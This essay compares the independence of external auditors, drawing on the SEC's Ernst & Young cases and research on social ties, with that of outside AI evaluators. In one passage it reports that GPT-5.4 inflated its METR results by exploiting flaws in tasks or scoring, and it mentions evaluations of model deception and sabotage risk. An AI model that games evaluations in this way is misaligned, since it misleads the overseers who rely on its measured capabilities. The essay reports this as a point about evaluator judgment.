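# Independence in form and independence in substance: external auditors and AI evaluators

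## Who hires the auditor and the AI evaluator

An external auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's accounts and gives a formal opinion on whether they are reliable. An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or examines its safety practices. Investors, customers and governments rely on such reviewers because they cannot check the company's claims themselves, but this makes sense only if the reviewer's judgment is independent of the company. Written rules secure part of this independence, for example by forbidding an auditor to own shares in a company it audits or to sell it certain other services. A reviewer that meets the written tests has independence in form. Independence in substance is broader and requires that the reviewer have no friendship or shared career with the company's executives, and no dependence on them, that could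 be expected to bias its judgment.

Independence in form and independence in substance diverged at a large American company that changed auditors in 2014. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, described the case in *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2021). The order does not name the company, but Fox Business, in *Ernst & Young to pay $10 million to settle SEC probe*, linked the accounting chief in the case to Sealed Air Corp. From 2004 to 2012, a manager at the audit firm Ernst & Young (EY) had worked closely with him at two other companies, both EY clients, and had become his trusted adviser. In January 2013 he moved to the company in the SEC case as chief accounting officer. Another firm had audited that company for decades, and he soon joined internal talks about putting the audit out to tender.

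Formally, the audit committee, made up of the directors who hire, pay and oversee the auditor, was in charge of the tender. It approved the rules, and the company invited four firms to compete on equal terms. But the accounting chief let EY help draft the tender documents, forwarded the rival bids to EY, and asked it to comment on the slides he would show the committee. When the incumbent firm cut its audit fees by five per cent in the last round, he sent EY the new bid seven minutes later. EY's final price was slightly higher than the incumbent's, so he deleted the budgeted expenses from the summary, and the committee saw a lower price. EY won the work and collected over $13 million in fees for 2015. The accounting chief's former adviser, by then a partner, helped lead the audit of accounts for which the chief was responsible.

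For more than four years, outsiders knew only that an audit committee had picked an auditor after a competitive search. The company learned the rest in May 2019 and dismissed both the accounting chief and EY. The SEC (2021) announced that EY had settled for a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. So EY did not pass every rule. The SEC relied on a general standard, whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor incapable of impartiality, and on the duty to describe relevant relationships to the audit committee before taking the job. The charge did not rest on a shareholding or a banned service. If the accounting chief had leaked nothing and had simply argued for the adviser he had trusted for eight years, EY would still have owed him the job, but the SEC would have had far less to charge.

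### The roles in a financial audit

Executives run the company and prepare its accounts. The board of directors, which the shareholders elect, oversees the executives and delegates oversight of the accounts to its audit committee. The committee engages an audit firm, and a partner of that firm signs the opinion. Most countries require public companies to have such an audit, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2019). Shareholders and lenders then use the accounts to decide where to put their money. The opinion gives them "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to affect an investor's decision. The public often mistakes the opinion for a guarantee against fraud, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists among the sector's lasting problems.

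A company pays the firm that audits it, so the choice of firm is sensitive. Before 2002, American executives often made that choice in practice. Enron, the energy company whose collapse discredited this arrangement, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The committee's members must be independent directors who take no other fees from the company. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

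The committee gained legal power over the appointment but less actual power, partly because it still needs the executives' help to run the process. Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024) describes the usual division of labour in Europe. The committee has authority over the tender, but management helps to write the request for proposals and the selection criteria, supplies the data firms use for their bids, and attends the meetings with the candidates. The committee then puts forward two firms to the full board. Each of management's tasks gave the accounting chief in the EY case an opportunity to influence the tender.

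An audit committee can lose its power over the choice of auditor even when the rules give it the decision. Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, followed one company's audit tender from the inside, under such rules. The competing firms focused on showing management how responsive they would be, and the committee handed the decision to management. This was a single case, but more recent interviews with 21 American partners at the Big Four, the largest audit firms, suggest a similar pattern. According to a summary by the American Accounting Association, the partners found audit committees more diligent and capable than before, but thought the chief executive or finance chief often still had the most actual influence over hiring and firing the auditor. These are perceptions, but they come from people who have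 to decide whom to win over when they compete for an audit.

The committee's own members may also owe something to the executives. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a trial court that had counted a director as independent of the founding family. The family had been instrumental in the director's career, including 28 years at the company, and the Supreme Court accepted this as adequate ground for doubting that he could decide impartially whether to sue them (Skadden, 2019). The case involved no auditor, but the dependence is of the same kind.

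### What makes an audit good

To ask whether such ties do harm, one needs a measure of the audit itself. The standard definition comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, who in 1981 defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. Written out:

audit quality = P(find the error) × P(report it, once found)

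If 100 companies' accounts each contain one material error, an auditor that finds 80 of the errors and reports 90 per cent of those exposes 72, so its quality is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A more skilful auditor that finds 90 but reports only half of them exposes 45. The share of errors found depends mostly on competence and effort, while the share of those that the auditor reports is what DeAngelo meant by independence. She argued that large audit firms should be more independent, since a firm with many clients has more to lose elsewhere if it gives in to one of them. EY is a very large firm, but the company in the 2014 tender became the biggest audit client of EY's Charlotte office, and the partners there may have weighed losing that client differently from the firm as a whole.

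A personal tie can raise an auditor's chance of finding an error but lower the chance of reporting it. A former colleague may know where the weak spots in the accounts are, or hear things that a stranger would not. If the chance of finding an error rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the chance of reporting it falls from 0.9 to 0.7, quality, the product of the two, drops from 0.72 to 0.63. If the chance of reporting falls only to 0.85, quality rises to about 0.77. The definition alone is therefore not enough to determine whether ties are harmful.

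Nobody can observe either probability directly, because an error that no one finds leaves no record. Researchers use proxies:

- A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. It is strong evidence that an audit missed or tolerated a material error, but it counts only the errors that later came to light.
- Abnormal accruals are a statistical sign of earnings management, the use of accounting choices to move profit towards a target. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash. If a company reports a profit of $100 million and took in $70 million of cash from its operations, accruals are $30 million. A model based on such things as sales growth and fixed assets might predict $18 million, and the other $12 million is "abnormal". It may be manipulation, or the model may simply fit that company badly.
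- A going-concern opinion is the auditor's warning of substantial doubt that the company can stay in business over the next year or so. Executives dislike it, so a readiness to issue one suggests backbone. A warning about a healthy company is an error too.
- A waived adjustment is a correction that the auditor proposed and then let the company leave out. This comes closest to DeAngelo's second factor, since the auditor has plainly found the error. The waiver can still be proper if the amount is trivial, and the records are seldom public.

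Studies usually combine several proxies for audit quality. *Cyber-security Incidents and Audit Quality* (Rosati et al., 2020) compares American firms that had suffered a data breach with similar firms that had not. After a breach, abnormal accruals fell, small profits and small earnings increases became rarer, going-concern opinions became more common, and restatements declined over the next two years. Rosati et al. infer that auditors worked harder to offset the added risk. Some of these changes could also have come from managers keeping more careful accounts after the breach. Most research in the field has this ambiguity because published accounts are the joint product of the company and its auditor.

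Even assessments of overall audit quality depend on how it is measured. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, a rate the board's chair called unacceptable. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, examined whether audit opinions proved right and judged their accuracy extraordinarily high. They estimated the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements at about 2.5 basis points, or 0.025 per cent, of average annual market value. Both findings can be true, because an auditor may do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct, and a measure based on restatements misses errors that remain hidden.

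### The AI evaluators

Outside review of AI developers is much younger and smaller. Brundage and colleagues, the main source on it, estimate that specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time. Their account is partly an insiders' one, because several of them work for evaluators it describes. The organisations below do much of the outside review of the most capable models.

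| Evaluator | Type | Main focus |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Private | How long and complex a task AI agents can complete alone; reviews of developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Private | Deception by models |
| SecureBio | Private | Biological risks |
| Irregular | Private | Cyber capabilities and security |
| Transluce | Private | Tests that look inside a model as well as at its answers |
| FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Haize Labs | Private | Whether attackers can break a model's safeguards |
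| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government | Tests before release, including cyber capabilities and safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Tests before release |

The UK institute is large for the field, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Apollo had roughly 15 to 20 people by Brundage and colleagues' count. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to work on shared standards.

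AI evaluators mostly test models, often shortly before release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims under test into what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. Such tests leave much to the evaluator's judgment. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a first pass suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer or cause alarm could have made a different choice about which successes to count.

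Reviews of safety practices are rarer. In these reviews, the evaluator reads the developer's own evidence and judges whether it supports the developer's conclusions. METR did this for a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and also said publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. An embedded assessment goes further and gives outsiders access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed this level of access as a goal.

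The developer usually selects the private evaluator. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, presents outside assessment as something that developers arrange "where appropriate", at a time and depth that suit the model and the risk. Developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts case by case, usually without an equivalent of the audit committee between the evaluator and the executives. Philanthropy and payments from developers fund the evaluators, except for the government institutes, which taxpayers fund.

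Findings from auditing apply to AI evaluation only to a limited extent. Auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules and follow professional standards in doing so, while AI evaluators have few settled standards for what to measure against or how to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes results hard to compare, and OpenAI still described standards as emerging in May 2026. DeAngelo's definition also presupposes that everyone can agree, at least afterwards, on what counted as an error, but two competent and honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether there was anything to report.

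Auditors also have more leverage over access than AI evaluators do. An audit firm that cannot see the records can refuse a clean opinion, which a listed company needs to meet its filing duties. An AI evaluator has no comparable leverage, because the developer decides what it may see and for how long. According to Brundage and colleagues, test periods rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days. Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read the answers, although OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have been able to use its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate steps, since GPT-5. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers needs their goodwill to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this creates quiet pressure to soften findings, but they infer this from the incentives. Researchers have tried to measure the effect among auditors,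 but nobody has yet measured it in AI evaluation.

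## Independence in form, in appearance, in fact and in substance

An auditor's independence can mean four different things, and a single auditor can have some of them while lacking others.

- Independence in form means meeting the written tests.
- Independence in appearance is what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude about the auditor's independence.
- Independence in fact, or independence of mind, is the state of mind in which the auditor's judgment is actually unbiased.
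- Independence in substance means having no social tie, professional tie or dependence on the client's executives that could be expected to bend judgment. A social tie is a personal connection such as friendship, a shared school or membership of the same club. A professional tie comes from work, such as past employment together or service on the same board.

Some authors use independence in fact and independence in substance interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone who has to check a reviewer. Independence in fact is a state of mind, which nobody can observe and even an honest auditor may misjudge. Cook (1950), a member of the SEC, warned accountants that the influences on their judgment are subtle and that in the most dangerous cases the accountant does not notice them. Independence in substance concerns relationships, which leave evidence. Employment records show whether two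 people worked together, and messages and expense claims may show whether they go on holiday together. A finding that an auditor lacks independence in substance is a prediction about people in that position, and it may be false of this particular auditor.

Independence in appearance is judged by a hypothetical outsider who knows the relevant facts. It differs from a good reputation because real investors seldom know those facts. EY looked independent to investors after the 2014 tender, but going by the SEC's findings, anyone who had read the accounting chief's emails would have seen that it was not.

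The boards that oversee auditors can also have the form of oversight without the substance. *Form versus Substance* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2008) considers what this means for auditors and researchers under different theories of corporate governance. Agency theory treats executives as agents who may enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense and the board as the shareholders' monitor, so it puts most weight on whether directors are independent. In resource dependence theory, a board is also a source of expertise and contacts, so a director with many ties to the industry may be worth having. Institutional theory holds that organisations often adopt a structure because outsiders expect it, whether or not anyone uses it. On that view, an audit committee can have the right members and hold the right number of meetings while the executives make its decisions, much as in the tender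 that Fiolleau and colleagues followed. An auditor deciding how far to rely on a client's board then has to look at what the committee does.

### The written tests

SEC Rule 2-01, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, governs American auditors of listed companies. It combines a general standard with a list of prohibited relationships. Under the general standard, an auditor is not independent if it is incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it is incapable of such judgment. These two conditions correspond to independence in fact and independence in appearance. The SEC first considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, makes the auditor check its own work, or makes it part of the client's management or the client's advocate.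 Friendship does not clearly fit any of these categories, but the SEC also considers all other relevant circumstances.

The list is far more specific:

| Subject | Main prohibitions |
|---|---|
| Investments | Any direct investment in the client, however small; any material indirect one |
| Loans and accounts | Most loans to or from the client or its senior people; consumer debt to a client above $10,000 |
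| Family | A spouse, parent, child or sibling in an accounting or financial oversight role at the client |
| Employment | Working for the client or sitting on its board while at the audit firm |
| Business | Direct or material indirect business relationships with the client or its decision-makers |
| Services | Bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit, legal work, recruitment of executives and others |
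| Fees | Any fee that depends on the result |
| Time | More than five consecutive years as lead partner, followed by five years away |

The bans on investments cover the audit team, the team's superiors up to the firm's chief executive, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all these people. They do not cover friends or former colleagues.

A cooling-off period is a required wait before someone moves between a reviewer and the organisation it reviewed. Under Rule 2-01, an audit firm loses its independence if the client hires a recent member of the audit team into a role with influence over the accounts. Suppose a company whose financial year is the calendar year files its 2025 annual report on 1 March 2026. The audit of 2026 then counts as starting on 2 March. If the company hires a finance chief in October 2026 who worked on its audit in January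 2026, the firm is not independent, because she was on the audit team within the year before 2 March. There are exceptions for people below the lead partner who put in ten hours or fewer, for mergers and for emergencies. A former employee of the client may join the audit firm but may not take part in, or influence, the audit of any period in which he worked for the client.

Neither the cooling-off rule nor the limit on a partner's years of service would have stopped the appointment in the 2014 tender. The cooling-off rule would not have applied because the accounting chief had come from an EY client, not an EY audit team. The limit on years of service applies to each client separately, so the eight years he and his adviser had worked together did not count at the new company.

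Audit committee members are subject to their own written independence rules. Besides the ban on other fees from the company, SEC Rule 10A-3 bars them from being affiliated with it. The stock exchanges add their own criteria. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director is not independent if the company has employed him in the last three years, or has paid him more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, apart from his fees as a director. The board must also determine that he has no material relationship with the company. His fellow directors, usually including the chief executive, therefore decide whether an old friendship with the chief executive matters.

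The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, which many countries use as the basis for their own rules, addresses personal relationships more directly. It recognises a "familiarity threat", the danger that a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. An audit team member who is close to a director or senior finance employee of the client must consult the firm, even if the two are not related. The firm considers the nature of the relationship and both people's positions. It may then remove the member from the team, assign them to other parts of the audit, or have someone else review their work. The code therefore requires a judgment about friendships but does not ban them. The American approach is stricter once there is a breach. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, stressed in *The Critical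 Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* that no safeguard can cure a violation of the SEC rule.

The SEC is reviewing its auditor independence rules but had proposed no changes by July 2026. The previous revision, in 2020, did not change the general standard. The Texas accountants' society TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) criticizes the SEC for not asking whether firms complied with the existing rules. In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference* (2025) that his staff were starting to explore whether the independence framework needed an update. In May 2026 he suggested that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its own older independence rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). *Conversation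 with SEC Leaders* (2026), from the audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, lists three steps: new staff guidance, work with the PCAOB on its rules, and possibly a revision of the SEC's rules, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest.

SEC Chief Accountant Hohl denies that the aim is to weaken the auditor independence rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports concerns about private equity investment in audit firms, the spread of AI, and large multinationals' lack of eligible auditors, but none about personal ties.

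### Hard cases

The four notions come apart most clearly in cases where the written tests and common sense disagree. The auditors in this table are invented.

| Auditor | In form | In appearance | In substance | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend of the finance chief, owns no shares | Yes | Probably not | No | Unknown |
| Has no ties, but her husband owns $200 of shares | No | Probably | Yes | Very likely |
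| Has many ties and a record of sternness | Yes | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Has no ties but dislikes the company | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |

The auditor who is friends with the finance chief breaks none of the listed bans. He may still fail the general standard, but only if the friendship is close enough to make a reasonable investor doubt his impartiality. The SEC will consider that question only if someone reports the friendship.

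The husband's shares clearly breach the rule, although they could hardly influence anyone. If his wife ignored an error and that kept the share price ten per cent too high, the couple would be $20 better off. The rule sets no minimum for direct investments, so the firm is not independent. The rule makes some allowance for accidents. A family that inherits shares has 30 days to sell them, and a firm with good internal controls keeps its independence if the partner did not know about the problem and corrected it promptly.

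The hardest of the four cases is the stern auditor, who trained alongside half of the client's finance department and plays golf with the chair, but has made the company correct its draft accounts three years in a row. A director who knew this might reasonably prefer her to a timid stranger. Investors cannot see the corrections, because changes made before publication leave no public record. They would have to rely on the word of people who know her, many of whom are her friends. A ban on close ties would have a real drawback, because it would exclude her along with the auditors whose friendships do affect their work.

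Independence in substance does not guarantee independence in fact, because ties and dependence are only some of the causes of bias. An auditor who has no ties to a company and does not depend on it may still be biased against it out of dislike.

An AI evaluator is in the same position as the finance chief's friend if it owns no shares in a developer but its lead tester is a close friend of the developer's head of safety.

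### The Ernst & Young cases of 2016

In September 2016 the SEC brought its first enforcement cases over close personal relationships between auditors and clients. According to the SEC's *Ernst & Young, Former Partners Charged With Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2016), EY had assigned a senior partner to improve relations with a New York company it regarded as a "troubled account". From 2012 to 2015, he and the company's finance chief stayed overnight at each other's homes, travelled together with their families and exchanged hundreds of personal messages. The partner also befriended the finance chief's son and often treated both of them to sporting events. Some colleagues noticed how much he was spending on entertainment but did not check whether he was still independent.

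At another client, a partner on the audit team had a romantic relationship with the chief accounting officer. The partner who supervised her knew of facts that suggested this but did not look into them properly. EY paid $9.3 million to settle both cases. Neither the firm nor the individuals admitted or denied the findings. The individual penalties were small, at $25,000 to $45,000, but the SEC also suspended the auditors from practising before it. They could apply for reinstatement after three years.

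EY's procedure for checking independence was to ask its staff about family, employment and financial relationships with clients, which are roughly the subjects on the SEC's list. It did not specifically ask about close relationships outside the family. The SEC did not identify an error in either company's accounts in its announcement. EY's offence was to state in its audit reports that it was independent when, on the SEC's findings, it was not, so the SEC did not have to show that either friendship had changed an audit opinion, which would have been very hard to prove.

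These cases show that the general standard can apply to friendships, but the SEC seldom uses it that way. Munter called compliance with the list "necessary but not sufficient" and warned firms against treating the rule as a checklist. He also counted only four cases in the previous decade that rested mainly on the general standard. All four were against EY: the two cases of 2016, the case over the 2014 tender, and an earlier one about lobbying for audit clients. Partners at other audit firms probably make friends with their clients too, and the SEC probably seldom learns of it, although the count leaves out cases in which a firm also broke a specific ban.

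Enforcement can also turn a matter of substance into one of form. After the 2016 cases, the law firm Davis Polk told companies in *Implications for Issuers from Recent Auditor Independence Enforcement Cases* that auditors might start asking management about personal relationships with the audit staff. Once a firm asks everyone that question every year, answering it becomes another formal test.

### Oracle and SB 21

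Courts have to decide how much friendship matters when directors investigate other directors. In 2001, shareholders of the software company Oracle sued several of its directors for insider trading. The board appointed a special committee of two directors to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Neither had been on the board at the time of the trades, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. After investigating, the committee asked the court to end the lawsuit.

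Both members were professors at Stanford University, and so was one of the accused directors. *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) records that this director had taught one of them during that member's doctoral studies, and that the two still served together on a steering committee. Other defendants also had ties to Stanford, including large donations. None of the defendants controlled the two professors' jobs or pay. The Delaware Court of Chancery nevertheless asked whether a director was, "for any substantial reason", unable to decide with only the company's interests in mind, and it refused to end the lawsuit.

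The judge, Leo Strine, objected to the professors' ties, and thus to their independence in substance, without having to decide whether they were independent in fact. He did not conclude that they had knowingly favoured anyone. The committee's conclusion may well have been right, since in 2004 he ruled for the defendants on the insider trading claims.

The result depended heavily on the burden of proof, because the committee had to prove its own independence and any serious doubt counted against it. H2O's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, an open legal casebook, notes that the same facts might not have been troublesome at an earlier stage of such a lawsuit, when the shareholders bear the burden.

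In March 2025 Delaware changed its law in the opposite direction with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which governs transactions in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. If the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, the court must presume that he is disinterested in a transaction to which he is not a party. A shareholder can rebut this only with substantial and particularised facts about a material interest or a material relationship. A friendship can still count as a material relationship, because the definition covers any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. But the shareholder now has to find out about the friendship first, and in Oracle the Stanford ties emerged only during discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence to each other.

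SB 21 does not expressly overrule Oracle, which concerned a committee's power to end a lawsuit. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, an early challenge to the statute, the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether the legislature could constitutionally restrict the Court of Chancery's powers in this way and apply the new law to past conduct. It did not have to decide how well stock-exchange criteria identify directors who can judge a friend impartially.

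### The argument over rules of form

One argument for written tests is that they are predictable. An audit firm needs to know whether it is independent before it accepts a client, since a mistake may force the company to have several years of accounts audited again. The firm can find out within days whether its partners own shares in the company. If the general standard were the only rule, the firm might learn years later that the SEC considered a friendship too close.

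Written tests are also easy to check. Audit firms with more than 500 listed clients must have an automated system that tracks the investments of partners and managers, but no comparable system could track their friendships.

The best argument for rules of form comes from Cook's point that accountants may not notice their own bias. If the test is whether a friendship is close enough to affect the audit, the partner is best placed to answer, but she may be mistaken and stands to lose a client. A rule against owning shares in the client doesn't depend on her judgment. If her husband owns some, he has to dispose of them, whatever she believes about her own integrity.

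Critics reply that the rules miss the relationships most likely to matter. A twenty-year friendship probably influences people more than $200 of shares, yet only the shares are on the list. The list also omits the gratitude an auditor may feel toward a finance chief who recommended them. An auditor may not recommend a particular candidate for finance chief to a client, but nothing on the list stops a finance chief from recommending an auditor, as long as the audit committee approves the engagement. Precise rules also allow people to stop just short of a breach and consider the matter closed, an attitude Munter observed in some firms. Strict rules can also leave a company with too few auditors to choose from. Ho reports that one audit committee chair told Hohl that the restrictions left the company with no choice at all.

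The general standard legally covers whatever the list omits, but four cases in ten years is a weak deterrent. A more promising approach is to extend the written tests to social and professional ties that can be checked with clear yes-or-no questions. A firm can ask whether an auditor and a client's executive have ever worked for the same employer, served on the same board, stayed at each other's homes or gone on holiday together. EY could have asked the last two questions in 2012, and truthful answers would have exposed the friendship with the finance chief.

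This would not capture everything, because gratitude is harder to detect than a shared holiday and people can lie about both. A "yes" also should not always disqualify a reviewer. In a small specialist field almost everyone has worked with everyone else, so a strict ban could exclude the most competent people, which is a particular concern in AI evaluation. The international code avoids this problem by making a close relationship a reason to consult, so the firm can keep the auditor and add a second reviewer. But the firm earns the fee, so it too has an interest in deciding that the friendship is harmless.

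## How social and professional ties affect audits

In more than twenty years of research, most studies have found weaker audits where auditors, audit committee members and executives have personal ties, although a few have found that ties help. The reason ties weaken audits matters when choosing a remedy, because a rule that deters deliberate favours may do nothing about a bias the auditor has not noticed.

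### How a tie can bias an honest auditor

People apply different rules to friends than to strangers. Kim (2009), in *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, cites research on the clothing trade in which buyers with social ties to a manufacturer found another use for faulty fabric instead of refusing it at the manufacturer's expense. An auditor who lets a friend's doubtful estimate stand makes a similar concession, but the shareholders bear the cost. The temptation is greater because, as He, Pittman and colleagues point out in *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, disappointing a friend has unpleasant consequences at once, while the consequences of a concession emerge slowly.

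Favours also create obligations, even between people who are not friends. He and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, clients accepted large corrections more readily after seeing the auditors waive some trivial ones. In the other, auditors reduced the corrections they asked for once the client had conceded immaterial points. The favour in the 2014 tender was much larger, since EY owed the whole audit engagement to the accounting chief.

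A shared identity can have a similar effect without friendship. Psychologists have found that people favour members of their own group even when the group is based on something trivial. For *Audit Committee Members' Social Identities and Corporate Governance Roles*, Obermire (2016) interviewed 26 audit committee members and concluded that their professional backgrounds appeared to influence how strongly they identified with management. She had expected former auditors to see themselves as monitors and chief executives to see themselves as management's partners. A committee member who has run a company may therefore sympathise with a chief executive he has never met.

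An auditor who hopes to work for the client one day has a reason to please its executives whether or not she likes them.

Moore, Bazerman and colleagues argued in 2006 that auditors who take in information from the client's point of view tend to read ambiguous data the way the client would like, and may not be aware of doing so. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million and the finance chief expects 2 per cent of it to go unpaid, while the evidence would support anything from 2 to 5 per cent. An auditor who knows nothing about the finance chief might settle on 3.5 per cent and ask for a correction of $1.5 million. An auditor who has known him for years as a careful man might accept 2 per cent without lying, and could defend the figure to herself and to any reviewer. AI evaluators have fewer settled standards than auditors, so by analogy this kind of bias may affect their work more.

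One objection to this account is that an audit firm's training and internal reviews leave the individual auditor hardly any discretion. DeAngelo's argument about large firms supports the objection, because it implies that they have good reason to catch a partner who is too lenient. Such controls probably work well against plain errors, but they work less well against a generous estimate, because the reviewer sees the same range of defensible figures. A more serious difficulty is that the account applies to every auditor whom a client pays, whether or not the two are friends, so it cannot show how much difference a personal tie makes. Measuring that difference requires comparing actual audits.

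### Ties between executives and directors

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, classified 87 per cent of boards at America's largest companies as independent by the conventional test, which considers only financial and family ties. When they also considered social ties to the chief executive, the share fell to 62 per cent. According to Kim, ten of the 13 directors at the healthcare company Cardinal Health passed the conventional test in 2000, but five of those ten had informal ties to the chief executive. One came from the same hometown as the chief executive, had graduated from the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

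Chief executives in the sample, which covers the Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005, received an average of $12.8 million a year in total pay. After allowing for company size, performance and other factors, Kim reports that they received about $3.3 million less where the board passed both the conventional test of independence and the test for social ties. Passing the conventional test alone made no detectable difference to total pay. The extra pay that went with social ties also preceded weaker operating performance, which would not be expected if the ties and the pay arose because companies that are hard to run need a well-paid chief executive and a board he can confide in.

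The measure of friendship is crude. Hwang and Kim counted a director and chief executive as tied if they shared at least two of six things: military service, a university they attended at about the same time, a region or foreign country of birth, an academic discipline, an industry, and a connection through another director. A director and chief executive who both had business degrees and were born in the American South would count as tied even if they had never spoken before the director's appointment.

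Another essay in Kim's dissertation, also written with Hwang, applies this approach to audit committees. The more ties a committee's members had to the chief executive, the larger the company's abnormal accruals, and the relation was stronger when the count included social ties as well as financial and family ones. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the formal rules, many companies' audit committees lost members with financial or family ties. At 11 per cent of these companies, the replacements had social ties instead, and those companies managed earnings more than the others. The group is small, but it is the clearest case in this literature of committees gaining independence in form while losing some in substance.

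Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, distinguished friendship ties, such as membership of the same clubs and charity boards, from professional acquaintance. Their sample covers about 2,000 American companies from 2004 to 2008, all subject to the post-Enron rules, and almost 40 per cent of the audit committee members had some social tie to the chief executive, according to Cooley's *Clubby Ties Bind Audit Committee Members and Executives*. The data on these ties came from BoardEx, a commercial database that held profiles of 600,000 business leaders (CPA Practice Advisor, 2014).

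Bruynseels and Cardinaels found that companies whose audit committees had friendship ties to the chief executive bought fewer audit services and managed their earnings more. These companies' auditors were also less likely to issue a going-concern opinion or to report weaknesses in internal controls. The researchers found no such harm from ties through professional "advice networks".

Auditors in this study gave fewer warnings even though they were not part of the friendships. A plausible reason is that auditors need the committee's support in a dispute with management. Earlier research summarised by He and colleagues found that committees more independent of management protect auditors from dismissal after an unwelcome opinion. An auditor who expects the committee to side with the chief executive has less reason to start a dispute. Evidence from Europe is thinner, but *Social ties between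 the CEO/CFO and the Audit committee in the European Union* (2016), a master's thesis on listed companies, also found weaker financial oversight where executives had ties to the committee.

### Ties between auditors and clients

Research on the auditor's own ties comes mostly from China, where at least two named individuals sign each audit report and the professional institute publishes details of their education. A study by He and colleagues examined 6,998 annual audits of listed companies between 2004 and 2010. In about 18 per cent of them, a member of the audit committee had attended the same university as one of the signing auditors.

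They compared three outcomes. A modified opinion is an audit report that is not entirely clean, for example because it contains a qualification or a warning note. The other two outcomes were later restatements and later penalties from regulators for misreporting. With a school tie, the odds of a modified opinion were about a third lower, the odds of a restatement 36 per cent higher and the odds of a penalty roughly 70 per cent higher. Applied to the average rates in the sample, these odds give approximately the following figures:

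| Outcome per 100 audits | No school tie | School tie |
|---|---|---|
| Modified opinion | 8 | 5.5 |
| Later restatement | 11 | 14 |
| Later penalty for misreporting | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Connected auditors issued fewer modified opinions, and the financial statements they gave clean reports were later restated more often, which suggests that they missed or tolerated real errors. The fall in modified opinions would be weak evidence on its own, because connected auditors might know their clients better and raise fewer false alarms. But in that case, restatements after their clean reports should have been no more common than after those of other auditors.

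Companies also paid connected auditors about 3 per cent more, or some 15,800 yuan on an average fee of 519,000 yuan. That was less than six months' starting pay for a graduate, while auditors responsible for a failed audit could lose their licences or go to prison. He and colleagues therefore doubted that the auditors were selling their opinions and thought a small favour had more likely created a sense of obligation. One of them, Wu Donghui, has since taken a harsher view in CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* (*guanxi* is the Chinese term for networks of personal relationships). He says there that trust from social ties "facilitates collusion", though the fee data fit the earlier explanation of a sense of obligation better.

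He and colleagues also argue that the harm was mainly where the tie was strongest, for instance where the connected member chaired the committee or had studied in the same department as the auditor. The evidence is weak. For modified opinions, the effect was statistically significant for connected chairs but not for other connected members, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two groups. In the published study, He, Rui and colleagues (2017) added ties between professors and former students and ties from past employment. The overall result stood, but they wrote more cautiously that the costs of such ties "may outweigh the benefits".

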